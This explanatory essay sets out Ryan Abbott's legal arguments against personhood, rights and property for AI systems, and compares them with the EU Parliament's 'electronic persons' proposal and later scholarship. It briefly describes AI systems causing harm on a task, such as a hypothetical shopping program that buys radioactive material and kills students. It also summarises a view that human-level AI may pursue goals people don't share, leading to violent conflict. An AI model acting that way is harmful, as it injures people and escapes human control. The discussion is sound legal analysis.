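# Ryan Abbott's case against legal personhood and rights for AI systems

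## What does Abbott say about the legal status of AI?

Ryan Abbott is a professor of law and health sciences at the University of Surrey in England. He is also a practising lawyer and a licensed physician in the United States. He wrote *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), about how the law should deal with artificial intelligence. He also leads the Artificial Inventor Project, which runs test cases around the world seeking patents and copyrights for things AI produced without a human inventor or author.

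Abbott thinks the law should hold people and AI to the same standards when they do the same things, and he would even name an AI as the inventor on a patent. He also thinks an AI should not be a legal person, hold rights or own property. These views seem to conflict at first, and explaining why he holds both requires a few legal terms.

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold its own rights or duties. This includes human beings, whom lawyers call natural persons, and companies, which can own buildings, sign contracts and sue in their own names. Being able to make something valuable is not enough to qualify. In *WIPO Magazine*, published by the UN's intellectual property agency, Abbott (2019) describes the case of Naruto, an Indonesian macaque that took a series of photographs. The campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals sued on Naruto's behalf, arguing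 that the monkey should own the copyright. The case failed because the US Congress had never authorised animals to sue under the Copyright Act.

Patent law separates inventing a thing from owning the patent on it. The inventor is whoever devised the invention, and the owner is whoever holds the patent. American law calls the decisive step in inventing "conception", which Abbott (2023) explained in written testimony to the US Senate as completing the mental part of the inventive act. If a chemist devises a drug at work, the chemist is the inventor, but the patent normally goes to the employer, either by contract or automatically by law. Companies own most patents, though in most countries a company can't be an inventor. Abbott wants the law to treat AI as it already treats many human inventors, by recognizing it as the inventor without giving it ownership of the patent.

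### AI legal neutrality

Abbott's main proposal in *The Reasonable Robot* is a principle he calls AI legal neutrality, which holds that "the law should not discriminate between AI and human behavior." The principle concerns what people and machines do and leaves open what they are. "AI can behave like a person, but it is not like a person," Abbott writes, and he accepts that the differences will sometimes call for different rules.

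Abbott offers neutrality as a default that lawmakers may depart from for good reason. Transparency, accountability and safety can all override it. For example, it could be right to send machines to mine a dangerous seam even if a human crew might do it more efficiently. An AI might be better than soldiers at finding and destroying military targets, but there could still be reasons to keep decisions about killing away from it. In the book's last chapter, Abbott argues that the principle is coherent even though it lets the law treat AI and people differently and will sometimes conflict with other aims of regulation. With so many exceptions, the default may decide few cases by itself, but under it anyone who wants a separate rule for machines must give a reason.

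Abbott also focused on conduct in his advice to the Senate. He proposed defining AI by its function, as an algorithm or machine that can complete tasks which would otherwise need cognition, so that the definition wouldn't depend on how engineers built it. He criticised the European Union's draft AI Act for banning social scoring (the grading of citizens by the state) only when an AI does it. He said an agency that graded every citizen with paper and pencil would be just as offensive to European values, so the ban should cover social scoring by any means.

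Neutrality would sometimes remove an advantage that AI has. Abbott argues, for example, that American tax law favours automation. Suppose a chatbot costs the retailer Sephora the same before tax as an employee who does the same job, or slightly more. The chatbot is still cheaper after tax, because Sephora pays no wage taxes on it and can sometimes deduct much of its cost up front. Abbott complains that "AI does not pay taxes!", but he isn't proposing to make AI a taxpayer. He considers abolishing payroll taxes on human workers, which would cost the US government around 35 percent of its revenue, and he prefers raising corporate and capital gains taxes to taxing AI specifically. These changes would alter the obligations of companies and workers without giving the chatbot any legal status.

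Abbott also says that the book "does not advocate for AI's having rights or legal personhood". He distinguishes neutrality from moral non-discrimination. Laws against discrimination exist mainly to be fair to people who have been treated badly, but they can also make markets more competitive and efficient. He is concerned here only with the market benefit. He does not think the law wrongs a machine by treating it worse than a person, and he defends neutrality because people would be better off under it.

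### The accident rule

Road accidents show most clearly how equal standards can work without personhood. When a human driver hits someone, courts generally apply negligence law and ask whether the driver was less careful than a hypothetical reasonable person would have been. In Abbott's example, a child runs into the street, and the driver is liable if a reasonable person would have avoided the child but otherwise owes nothing.

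A driverless car is a product, so its manufacturers and retailers are strictly liable for harm it causes if it is defective or they misrepresented its properties, even if they were careful. Abbott thinks this is a good rule for most products because it pushes manufacturers to make them safer. But he thinks it backfires when a product is already safer than the human it would replace, because the extra liability makes the product more expensive and fewer people adopt it. He points out that about 94 percent of crashes involve human error and that more than a million people die on the world's roads each year.

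Abbott instead proposes judging the machine's act by the test used for people. A court would ask whether the car's act would have fallen below the standard of a reasonable person if a person had done it, and if so, the manufacturer would pay.

In JURIST's *A Review of "The Reasonable Robot"*, published in October 2020, the law student Connor Haaland applies the example of the child to a driverless car. A child darts out and the car hits it. Under Abbott's rule, the manufacturer would pay if a reasonable driver could have stopped. Otherwise it would owe nothing, just as a human driver would owe nothing. Under strict liability the manufacturer might have to pay even then. Strict liability as Abbott describes it requires a defect or a misrepresentation, so Haaland overstates the contrast in saying that it would attach to any accident the car causes. The two rules would give different results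 if, say, a faulty sensor missed a child whom no human driver could have avoided either. Strict liability would then give the family a claim that Abbott's rule would deny them. Abbott's rule would therefore leave some families without compensation in order to encourage safer cars, and whether that is justified depends on how many accidents the cars prevent.

None of this requires the car to be a legal person. The negligence test is objective, meaning that a court measures the act against a standard and usually does not need to know what the driver was thinking, so the test can be applied to a machine that may not think at all. The car is treated like a human driver only in the test for fault. Liability then goes to a company that already exists in law and has money. Abbott is explicit that the AI itself would never be liable, since it is somebody's property, has no funds, and does not respond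 to the threat of a lawsuit as people do.

Abbott expects the comparison to reverse in time. Once driverless cars almost never crash, he thinks courts should hold human drivers to the standard of the machine, which is where the book gets its title. A woman who hits a child at night because she could not stop is probably not liable today, but under that standard she would be liable if an AI could have stopped. In an interview with The Breaker, *AI challenges traditional concepts of human exceptionality*, he imagined a car with a button that hands the driving to an AI that never crashes. Somebody who ignores the button and hurts a pedestrian has probably been negligent in choosing to drive. Abbott would still let people drive but make them pay for the injuries they cause. His scheme therefore also leaves the status of human beings unchanged, although it makes their duties much heavier.

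### The disclaimers, 2019 to 2025

Since the Artificial Inventor Project became public, Abbott has denied wanting AI to own property or be a legal person. He usually makes two claims without distinguishing them, that an AI is not a legal person under present law and so cannot own property, and that it should not be one. A legislature could change the law, so only the second claim responds to reformers such as the members of the European Parliament who in 2017 asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for advanced robots.

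In a *WIPO Magazine* article of 11 December 2019, Abbott wrote that AI systems have neither legal nor moral rights and so cannot own property. He added that changing the law to let them own property would bring significant costs and no obvious benefits. Four months earlier, his team had announced two patent filings that named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor and the system's owner as the applicant. Many of the objections concerned AI ownership, and Abbott was plainly irritated. "We have never suggested this," he wrote of the idea that an AI would own a patent, adding that he knew of nobody who seriously argued for it.

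The book followed in June 2020, with more careful wording. Abbott writes that it "does not advocate" personhood, which is a weaker claim than that personhood would be wrong. He allows that treating an AI as if it deserved rights could be justified if it benefited people, for example if a driverless car needed to hold its own insurance policy to cover injured pedestrians. He also doubts that any single legal change, such as giving AI a personality like a corporation's, would solve the problems in every area of law.

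On 1 June 2023, Abbott submitted written testimony to the US Senate's subcommittee on intellectual property, ahead of a hearing on AI and patents six days later. He wrote that "AI is not a legal person and cannot own property," and that it would also be undesirable, as a matter of policy, for an AI to be a legal person or own property. He had good reason to add the policy claim, because his testimony asked Congress to amend the Patent Act so that an AI could be an inventor, and someone asking for new law can't dismiss a different reform merely because current law is against it.

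The Breaker, a publication by journalism students at Bournemouth University, published an interview with Abbott on its site on 23 May 2025. By then he was discussing copyright as well as patents, and he said there were good reasons to name an AI as the author of a work. He did not count ownership among them, saying the AI can't own anything because "It's not a legal person and it wouldn't make sense."

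Abbott's claim about present law stays the same across these six years. His judgment about policy sounds firmer, going from "no obvious benefits" to "undesirable" to not making sense, and the exception for cars with insurance policies appears only in the book. These differences are weak evidence that his view changed, because the last remark is half a sentence in a conversation about something else, and the 150-page book had more room for exceptions than his testimony to a Senate subcommittee. In the book, which gives the fullest version of his view, he opposes personhood for AI unless some particular grant of rights turned out to be useful to human beings.

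### Craig's objection

Carys Craig, a law professor at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, published the most direct criticism of neutrality, *The Relational Robot*, in a 2022 issue of the *Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies*. Craig (2022) finds the principle interesting but potentially dangerous as a default. She thinks it focuses too much on the individual person or thing and relies on analogies that falsely equate humans with robots. She doesn't reject neutrality between technologies altogether, but her version would identify the purpose of a body of law and pursue it consistently, with attention to how people and machines relate in society. She thinks it is wrong to start from rules designed to disregard the differences between them.

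Craig's objection applies to the accident rule. When a court finds a human driver negligent, the finding can make that driver and others more careful. Abbott concedes that a car does not respond to liability in this way, so when a court applies the same test to a machine, the test instead determines what the manufacturer must pay for putting it on the road. Someone following Craig's approach would probably begin with the relationship between a company that profits from the cars and the pedestrians who have to share the street with them. They might well favor strict liability, even though the car and the human driver had done exactly the same thing.

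Abbott answered in the same issue with *Rational Robots* (2022), a response to Craig and to other commentary on the book. *The Reasonable Robot* already contains much of what he needs for a defence. Abbott favours negligence because he expects it to reduce deaths, not because a car resembles a driver, and he justifies neutrality in general as a way of helping the law achieve its underlying policy goals. This is an argument from purposes, the kind Craig asks for. They still disagree about where to start. Abbott begins with equal treatment and looks for reasons to depart from it, while Craig begins with what the law is trying to do and treats equal treatment as one possible result.

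Craig accuses Abbott of overlooking the differences between people and machines, but this does little harm to his case against AI personhood. Abbott refuses to give AI rights because of those very differences, especially that an AI lacks humanlike consciousness and has no interests of its own. If Craig is right that they matter more than he allows, the case against personhood gets stronger. Her criticism has more force against his assumption that the law can treat human and AI conduct alike without changing AI's legal status. This is easy enough for driving, because a court can judge how a car behaved without deciding the car's status. It is harder for inventing, because in most countries the word "inventor" already means a natural person, who is also the patent's first owner.

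## Why does Abbott oppose making AI a legal person?

Abbott's first reason is moral. The introduction to *The Reasonable Robot* says that AI lacks humanlike consciousness and interests and so "does not morally deserve rights". On this view, a deleted chatbot has not been harmed, unlike a kicked dog. Abbott therefore thinks the law should only treat AI as if it deserved rights when that would benefit people, not for the AI's own sake.

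That last condition allows an exception, and companies show how large it could be. Companies have no feelings either, but the law gives them rights because this makes human commerce more efficient. Abbott places them in "our legal community but not our moral community". He applies the same reasoning to his example of the driverless car with its own insurance policy. The moral premise alone therefore can't rule out legal personhood for AI, so Abbott also has to show that granting it would do people more harm than good.

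He made that case most fully a year before the book, in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), written with Alex Sarch, a legal philosopher at Surrey. The paper asks whether a court should ever convict an AI of a crime. A court can only charge and convict a legal person, so anyone who wants to punish an AI must first make it one.

### A crime with no criminal behind it

Abbott and Sarch open with Random Darknet Shopper, a real program that was part of an art project. It received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace, and a Swiss gallery exhibited its purchases. When it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, the police seized the program and the goods, but later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

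In that case there were people to prosecute, including whoever supplied the bitcoin. Abbott and Sarch then imagine a harder case, in which a "Harvard Automated Shopper" buys class materials for new students and learns from what students write online about their engineering projects. It orders radioactive material on the dark web and has it shipped to student housing, and students die. Nobody could have foreseen this, and both the programmers and Harvard had lawful aims and took reasonable care.

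Criminal law has several ways to hold people responsible for a harmful act they did not directly intend or carry out, but none of them works here. An adult who uses a five-year-old to deliver drugs is guilty of the delivery, but nobody meant the shopper to do anything illegal. Negligence does not apply because a reasonable person would not have foreseen the risk. A burglar whose victim dies of fright can be guilty of murder, but that rule requires an underlying crime, and Harvard and the programmers committed none. A legislature could make it an offence to develop any system that might foreseeably cause some serious harm, but Abbott and Sarch answer that most early developers of the internet would then probably be guilty.

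Abbott and Sarch call this kind of case a Hard AI Crime and think it gives the strongest argument for convicting the machine. They reject the objection that convicting a machine is confused, like hitting a computer when it crashes. A sentence won't deter today's machines, but it could deter the developers and owners who would lose money if a court had the machine destroyed. A conviction could also give victims some vindication, because the state would be condemning what happened to them.

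The main obstacle to convicting an AI is that most crimes require a guilty mind. Courts solve this for companies by treating an employee's state of mind as the company's own, but in the Harvard case there is no guilty employee. Abbott and Sarch suggest that a legislature could create offences for AI that need no guilty mind, or that courts could define a machine's intentions by its behaviour. They borrow the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that someone who intends an outcome keeps adjusting what they do to make it more likely. If a self-driving car hit a pedestrian, a court could ask whether the car had been monitoring the road for ways to cause the collision and steering accordingly.

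The moral premise that counts against giving an AI rights also weakens one objection to punishing it. Many legal scholars object to offences without fault because they allow innocent people to be punished. Abbott and Sarch think this objection has little force when the offender is a machine that isn't conscious and has no well-being to damage, though they add in a footnote that this would change if AIs could feel pleasure and pain.

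Abbott and Sarch contrast two philosophers' accounts of what an interest is. Philippa Foot held that things can be good or bad for a plant because of how its kind lives and grows, and an AI might have interests in that minimal sense, such as staying in working order. Joel Feinberg held that real interests require desires and at least rudimentary awareness. Abbott's argument depends on something like Feinberg's account, because on Foot's account a machine could already have interests of a kind.

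### Hallevy and Hu

Some scholars would convict AI systems of crimes. Gabriel Hallevy is probably the best known of them. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) proposes three models of liability. In the first, a guilty human uses the AI as an instrument. In the second, the human is liable for the natural and probable consequences of programming or using it. In the third, the AI itself is liable, and Hallevy sees no reason to exempt an AI that meets every element of an offence. He sounds more reluctant in the preface to a book on the subject, where he grants that perhaps no machine should face criminal liability yet, but calls such liability an "odd consequence" that is inevitable unless the law changes its basic definitions.

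Abbott and Sarch don't think an AI could be convicted of a crime under present law. Every crime requires a voluntary act, which normally means a movement guided by a conscious mind. A legislature would have to change that requirement for AI, or impose new duties on AI and punish it for failing to meet them. If they are right, conviction isn't inevitable, and legislators can ask whether convicting AI is worth the trouble.

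In *Robot Criminals*, Hu (2019) would convict only robots that can make moral decisions, act on them and communicate their reasons. She argues that calling such a robot a criminal would censure the wrong and ease the victims' distress, and might help identify the people at fault. Its manufacturer and owner would remain liable for their own crimes. Abbott and Sarch accept that conviction could have benefits like these, but they worry that punishing a machine to satisfy angry people would resemble mob justice. Hu's conditions also may not cover Abbott and Sarch's hardest case, a program that picks out class materials. If the program never makes a moral decision, Hu would have no grounds to convict it either.

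### What legal personality would cost

Abbott and Sarch conclude that the case for punishing AI is coherent but that the drawbacks are too great. Some of the drawbacks are practical. Courts might need experts to explain how a particular system worked before they could say what it "intended", and an AI running on a blockchain could be hard to switch off. The more serious drawbacks come from giving AI legal personality.

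Abbott and Sarch don't assume that an AI person would have all the rights of a human being. If AIs could vote, for example, anybody could win an election by creating enough of them. Legal persons don't all have the same rights. Children lack some of the rights that adults have, and companies can't marry or hold public office. Abbott and Sarch concede that an AI's legal personality "could consist solely of obligations", so a court could convict an AI that had no rights.

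Even so, Abbott and Sarch expect people to attribute more human qualities to machines if the state holds machines to account as it does members of society. People who think of an AI as human expect it to follow social norms and overestimate what it can do. This is dangerous when they have to trust it, especially if they are vulnerable. Some people might attack or vandalise machines, and others might grow anxious about their own standing. Abbott and Sarch draw on research into how people respond to humanlike robots, but they are making their own inference that legal status would have a similar effect to a humanlike appearance. Most people will never attend an AI's trial, and a chatbot's manner probably affects them more than its legal status.

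Abbott and Sarch worry most about rights creep, the tendency of an entity's rights to multiply once it has been given a few. Their example is the American company. In 1933 Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting in the Supreme Court case *Liggett v. Lee*, warned that companies with too many rights could come to dominate the state. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Court held that the government could not restrict companies' independent spending on political communications. Four years later, in *Hobby Lobby*, it recognised a for-profit company's claim to religious belief. Abbott and Sarch fear that AI could follow the same path even if it started with no rights, and that its rights would then restrict what people can do.

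The comparison is weaker for an AI that has only duties. Companies could own property, make contracts and sue long before these rulings. They had money for lawyers and human owners who stood to gain if they won. An AI with only duties would have no money and no power to sue, so it could not press for more rights as companies did.

But once such an AI stood trial, it would be hard to deny it rights. A criminal defendant is normally entitled to know the charge, to have a lawyer and to appeal. If the legislature gave the AI these protections, the AI would have rights as well as duties. If the legislature refused, a conviction would carry less authority and so do less for the victims. The AI's owner would also have a motive to demand a proper defence, because the owner would lose the machine if the court ordered it destroyed. Congress could pass a law denying AI persons rights, but it could not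 overrule a Supreme Court decision that the Constitution gives them some.

The argument therefore still holds despite the concession, but only as a warning. The history of companies shows that a legal person's rights can grow far beyond what lawmakers first gave it, but not how likely this is for AI. Abbott and Sarch don't estimate the likelihood either.

In *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, Su and Teo (2026) take nearly the opposite view of the danger. They defend AI rights as a way to counter the concentration of corporate power over AI systems, and they reject the objection that such rights would multiply. Like Abbott when he allows his exception, they separate rights from consciousness. The effect of their proposal would depend on who exercised the rights for the AI. If its owner did, the rights could strengthen the companies that Su and Teo hope to restrain.

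### The Responsible Person

Abbott and Sarch offer an alternative to legal personality for dealing with Hard AI Crimes, because the drawbacks of personality would matter less if there were no other option. They would create new offences for people, such as recklessly misusing an AI or failing to test and monitor one properly. They would also make a human or company, called the Responsible Person, answerable for each AI.

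One way to do this would be a public register, with a penalty for running an unregistered AI, like that for driving without a licence. But even a simple program might cause serious harm, so people would have to register every AI. Abbott and Sarch prefer a default rule. For a commercial product, the Responsible Person would be the manufacturer or supplier. For any other AI, it would be the owner, or the developer if there was no owner, or the user if nobody could identify a developer. If one AI created another, responsibility could go back to the owner of the original. The parties could agree on somebody else, but a supplier could not shift its liability to consumers. Abbott and Sarch admit that the rule would not cover an AI with no owner, no known developer and no user.

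In the Harvard case, the Responsible Person would be the supplier if Harvard had bought the shopping program, or Harvard itself if it had built the program for its own use. Abbott and Sarch favor a version in which that party would be guilty only if it had negligently or recklessly broken a new legal duty, such as a duty to supervise the program's purchases. But everybody in their example took reasonable care, so if Harvard had also met the new duties, there would still be nobody to convict. The law could instead punish the Responsible Person regardless of fault, but they have "serious reservations" about doing that to people. Their scheme would probably prevent some deaths by giving somebody a reason to watch the machine, but it wouldn't always produce the public condemnation that made punishing the AI seem worthwhile.

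Compensation is easier to secure. A civil court could make the Responsible Person pay without proof of fault, which troubles Abbott and Sarch much less than a criminal penalty would. Alternatively, owners, developers or users could pay a tax into a fund for victims. They compare this to the American programme that taxes each vaccine to compensate people injured by vaccines. Such a fund also weakens Abbott's own example of a useful right, because there is no need for a driverless car to hold an insurance policy if the fund covers injured pedestrians.

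Abbott still held this view in 2025. He told The Breaker that criminal liability for AI could make sense in principle, but that machines acting on their own in such harmful ways were not yet a social problem and that broadening criminal liability would have many drawbacks. His answer could change if such cases became common.

### What could change his answer

Abbott's conclusion might also change if legal personhood offered a bigger benefit than insurance. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect human-level AI systems to pursue goals that people don't share, and warn that the resulting conflict could become catastrophically violent. They propose AI rights as a way to protect people. Their argument doesn't depend on AI deserving rights, so Abbott can't answer it by saying that AI doesn't deserve them. He would have to argue that rights wouldn't make people safer,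 or that rights creep would be worse than the danger they describe.

Other writers challenge the moral premise. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) consider what the law should do if somebody builds an AI that qualifies as a natural person. Abbott uses that term only for human beings, but they use it for anyone whose personhood exists before the state recognises it, just as a birth happens before a certificate records it. A company is different because the state creates it and can dissolve it. Their possible criteria for AI are reasoning, autonomy, an identity that persists over time, sentience or consciousness, a reliable inclination to act morally, and the ability to keep promises. They judge that today's large language models don't qualify, and they don't recommend building anything that would.

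Alexander and Simon therefore agree with Abbott about present systems. They disagree with him about what would follow if an AI did meet the criteria. The state would then be recognising a person, and Abbott's question of whether rights for AI would benefit people would no longer be enough. Abbott and Sarch did not try to settle that case. They put conscious machines "safely within the realm of science fiction" and joked that they would enjoy reading such machines' works on AI criminal liability.

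Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is less sure than Abbott about existing AI systems. *Business Standard* reported in October 2026 that the company calls itself highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether they matter for their own sake. At the time, Anthropic was banning sustained and needless cruelty towards them. Alexander and Simon also note its commitment to keep the weights of its released models, the learned numbers that make up a model, for at least as long as the company exists, with the models' welfare given as one reason. This uncertainty counts against stating flatly, as Abbott did in 2020, that AI lacks consciousness and interests, though it isn't evidence that Claude is conscious. Even an AI that could suffer might not need legal personhood, since many countries protect animals from cruelty without making them legal persons.

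If the premise failed, Abbott could no longer hold that AI should have rights only when people benefit. The worry about people seeing human qualities in machines would be much weaker, because some of those qualities would be real. Punishing an AI that had done nothing blameworthy would become unjust, as Abbott and Sarch accept in their footnote. Rights creep would be a different kind of problem, since it is not obviously bad for someone to gain rights they deserve.

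The argument about voting would still hold, because anyone who could make thousands of conscious AIs could swamp an election. The concern that rights for AI can restrict human freedom would also remain, though Alexander and Simon think courts could manage such conflicts. They would let the government suspend a dangerous AI, as it quarantines a sick person, if it preserved the AI's weights and state and reviewed the case regularly. This would require review boards, representatives for suspended AIs and perhaps a new government agency, so Abbott could still say that personhood is expensive.

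Abbott could also keep most of the Responsible Person scheme, because manufacturers and users can be negligent whether or not an AI is a natural person. The owner's place in the default order would be harder to defend, because human rights law forbids slavery and it is difficult to see how anyone could own an AI that really was a natural person.

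## How does his view differ from proposals for electronic persons?

The best-known proposal to make machines legal persons is in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution the European Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017. It addresses a problem close to the one Abbott and Sarch took up two years later. A robot that learns from experience may do harm that nobody foresaw, and the victim may be unable to find anyone who has to pay.

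### What Parliament adopted

The resolution only asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, for a proposal on the legal questions that robots might raise over the next 10 to 15 years. The Commission could decline if it gave reasons, according to the Estonian version of Parliament's press release, *Saadikud soovivad uusi robootikat käsitlevaid õigusnorme* (2017). The press release gives the vote as 396 in favour and 123 against, with 85 abstentions. *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary by Parliament's Legislative Observatory, gives it as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The first count is probably right, because the Brussels news service Agence Europe reported the same figures at the time in *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*.

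In paragraph 59, Parliament asked the Commission to study all possible ways of dealing with damage caused by robots, and listed six. The first was compulsory insurance, as for cars. The next four concerned compensation funds, including limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who paid into one, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. Only the sixth, paragraph 59(f), concerned legal status. Parliament suggested there that, in the long run, the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause", and that the status might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with others. That could include contracts, since members also worried about machines that choose whom to deal with and negotiate the terms.

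In paragraph 56, Parliament noted that "at least at the present stage" a human and not a robot must be responsible. It also thought that a robot's trainer should bear more responsibility the longer the robot was trained and the more autonomous it was.

An earlier draft, as quoted in ITPro's *Should working robots be considered "electronic persons"?*, proposed electronic persons with "specific rights and obligations", including the obligation to make good any damage. The adopted text keeps the duty to pay but drops the mention of rights.

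The proposal also covered fewer machines than Abbott writes about. Parliament's criteria for a smart robot include "at least a minor physical support", which seems to exclude programs with no body of their own, such as DABUS and Random Darknet Shopper, the program that bought Ecstasy. In *A Theory of Legal Personhood*, the legal theorist Kurki (2019) similarly objects to calling share-trading software a "robot trader", because the software is not a mechanical thing. Abbott and Sarch don't require a body, because an AI can do harm without acting physically.

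### A claim for one million euros

A hypothetical accident shows what electronic personality might change. Suppose a robot that has replaced a forklift driver in a warehouse injures a visitor, causing €1 million in damage. The robot is an electronic person and holds €200,000. The resolution leaves open whether the visitor could claim the rest from the robot's owner. The table compares both possibilities with Abbott's approaches, assuming that an electronic person must pay regardless of fault and that every company involved can afford its share.

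| Rule | Electronic person pays | Company pays | Visitor bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic person, no recourse to the owner | €200,000 | €0 | €800,000 |
| Electronic person, with recourse to the owner | €200,000 | €800,000 (owner) | €0 |
| Abbott's negligence rule, robot did worse than a reasonable person | None exists | €1 million (manufacturer) | €0 |
| Abbott's negligence rule, robot did no worse | None exists | €0 | €1 million |
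| Responsible Person, civil liability without fault | None exists | €1 million (supplier) | €0 |

Without recourse, the visitor loses €800,000 and the owner has less reason to keep the robot safe. In paragraph 52, Parliament said that, except in cases of property damage, the law should not restrict compensation merely because a machine caused the harm. But even if a court awarded the full €1 million, the visitor would collect only €200,000 unless insurance, a fund or the owner covered the rest.

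With recourse, the visitor recovers the full €1 million, but the new status adds little. The electronic person's €200,000 would have come from the owner or someone else behind the robot, so people and companies would pay the whole amount anyway. A €1 million insurance policy would protect the visitor just as well, and Parliament had already listed compulsory insurance as its first option.

Abbott's rules don't always help the visitor either. If the robot drove as well as a reasonable person would have, the visitor gets nothing under his negligence rule, which is worse than getting €200,000 from an electronic person. Making the Responsible Person pay without proof of fault would avoid this. Abbott meant the two schemes for different kinds of harm, so a legislature that adopted both would have to decide which applies to an ordinary accident.

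The Responsible Person scheme could also leave a shortfall if the supplier is a company with almost no money. Abbott and Sarch acknowledge this in a footnote, answering that people already use such companies to limit their liability, and that courts can "pierce the corporate veil", making the people behind a company pay when they have abused it. This would help a visitor injured by a sham company's robot, but probably not one injured by the robot of an honest company that was too small to pay.

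### What Abbott has said about the proposal

Abbott and Sarch give the resolution only a few sentences. They treat it as perhaps the most famous of many proposals for AI personality and say it proved highly controversial "even in such a speculative and tentative form". That phrase fairly describes paragraph 59(f) and is hardly a criticism. Their objections, including rights creep, come later and apply to legal personality for AI in general.

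They cite an open letter to the Commission as evidence of the controversy. Euronews (2018) reported in April that more than 150 experts in fields including robotics, law and ethics had signed it. The signatories called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and said that science fiction had distorted Parliament's idea of robots. The letter had 257 signatories by 8 June, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018). They argued that modelling the status on a natural person might give robots rights, which would contradict the European Convention on Human Rights.

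Other opponents also argued from human dignity. The law firm Pinsent Masons quoted an objection that recognising electronic persons would blur the boundary between humans and machines and could call Europe's "humanist foundations" into question. Abbott and Sarch have a related worry that people might become anxious about their own status, but they treat this as one drawback among several. They cite the letter without adopting its human rights argument, and they put "experts" in quotation marks, so the citation is poor evidence that Abbott shared the signatories' reasons.

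Abbott's work for the Commission is better evidence of his position on the proposal. CR-online (2019) lists him as a member of the Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies, which advised the Commission. The group concluded in 2019 that it was "not necessary" to give autonomous systems legal personality, because existing persons or bodies can and should answer for the harm. Its full report also has sections on insurance and compensation funds, the other remedies on Parliament's list. The report was joint, so its wording can't be credited to Abbott personally, but its conclusion closely matches his own work. Shortly before the experts presented it to Parliament's legal affairs committee in January 2020, Agence Europe wrote in *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments'* that the Commission might well ignore Parliament's request for robot personality.

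### Is the status needed?

Abbott and the Parliament of 2017 both based their positions on what benefits people. Parliament suggested electronic persons so that victims would be compensated, and didn't argue that robots deserved anything. It also shared one of Abbott's worries, asking for special attention to the emotional attachments that children, elderly people and people with disabilities might form with robots. Abbott's driverless car with its own insurance policy resembles an electronic person. They differ over whether the status is needed, though Parliament only asked the Commission to examine that question.

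Abbott's view and the proposals also differ over property. An electronic person can't pay for damage unless it has money or insurance, so paragraph 59(f) probably requires a robot to own something, and Abbott opposes robots owning property. Under either view, someone would own the robot itself. Parliament's paragraphs on intellectual property call for a "technologically neutral approach", a phrase that sounds like Abbott's principle of neutrality, but they don't propose that robots own what they produce.

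The adopted text gives an electronic person a duty but no stated rights. But Abbott and Sarch's fear of rights creep is more plausible for Parliament's electronic person than for a convicted AI that owns nothing. A robot with €200,000 could lose that money in court, and an owner who had to replenish it after every accident would have good reason to hire the robot a lawyer.

Legal scholars had proposed broader kinds of AI personality long before 2017. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the American law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee or claim constitutional rights. A trustee legally owns property and manages it for somebody else, so Abbott's objection to AI ownership would rule out an AI trustee, however competent. Abbott and Sarch summarise Samir Chopra and Laurence White's *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011)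 as arguing that AI could and should have legal personality in the near future. Chopra and White were especially interested in software that makes contracts for its users. Abbott would presumably let such a contract bind the user without giving the software any legal status of its own.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant responded directly to Parliament in 2017. They see legal personality as a useful fiction made up of separate rights and duties, so a legislature creating electronic persons would have to specify which ones they had. They warn that new legal persons have sometimes been accountable but had no money, or had plenty of money but were not accountable. The warehouse robot with €200,000 is an example of the first problem. Like Abbott, they ask whether the change would benefit people, and they conclude that the drawbacks are too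 great. They worry more than he does about the difficulty of holding an electronic person to account, and less about the possibility that its rights would multiply.

### Later decisions in Europe and the United States

Parliament abandoned the idea on 20 October 2020. In a resolution on civil liability for AI, members said that legal personality for AI systems was unnecessary, because somebody has nearly always built, deployed or interfered with a system that causes harm. They proposed instead making operators of high-risk AI systems liable without proof of fault. In a resolution on intellectual property adopted the same day, they said that legal personality for AI would be inappropriate and would harm the incentives of human creators.

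The 2020 liability resolution is very close to the expert group's advice. A 2025 study for the European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, places the group's report between the 2017 resolution and Parliament's own proposal for a liability regulation. It is therefore plausible that the experts helped to change members' minds, though the open letter's signatories and other critics had also been pressing them.

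Some American states have prohibited AI personhood. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, and a 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. These laws go further than Abbott, who would make an exception for a right that turns out to be useful to people. They also can't fully prevent rights creep, because a state can't stop Congress from creating a new kind of legal person.

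### The debate in 2026

The idea still has supporters. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined a plan for "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* in June. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, presents legal personhood as a practical tool for cases where it is hard to attribute an AI's actions to its developers, operators or users. Parliament described nearly the same problem in 2017, and Abbott's answer would again be to have the law name a responsible person or company in advance.

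Jason Allen and Florian Gamper are closer to Abbott. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026), they reject both legal personality for AI and the view that AI systems are "mere tools", and hold that liability must ultimately fall on natural or legal persons. Depending on how transparent, supervised and predictable a system is, they would have a regulator apply ordinary fault rules, impose strict liability or ban the use altogether. Abbott starts by asking how a reasonable person would have acted, so his rule would normally apply the same test to two robots that made the same mistake, even if one was much harder to predict.

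Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, studies what happens when an AI entity has too little money to pay for the harm it does. In his abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), he points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can spread a business across many of them. In the invented example, suppose the warehouse owner has ten robots, each an electronic person with €200,000. A visitor injured by one robot could recover only €200,000 of the €2 million they hold in total.

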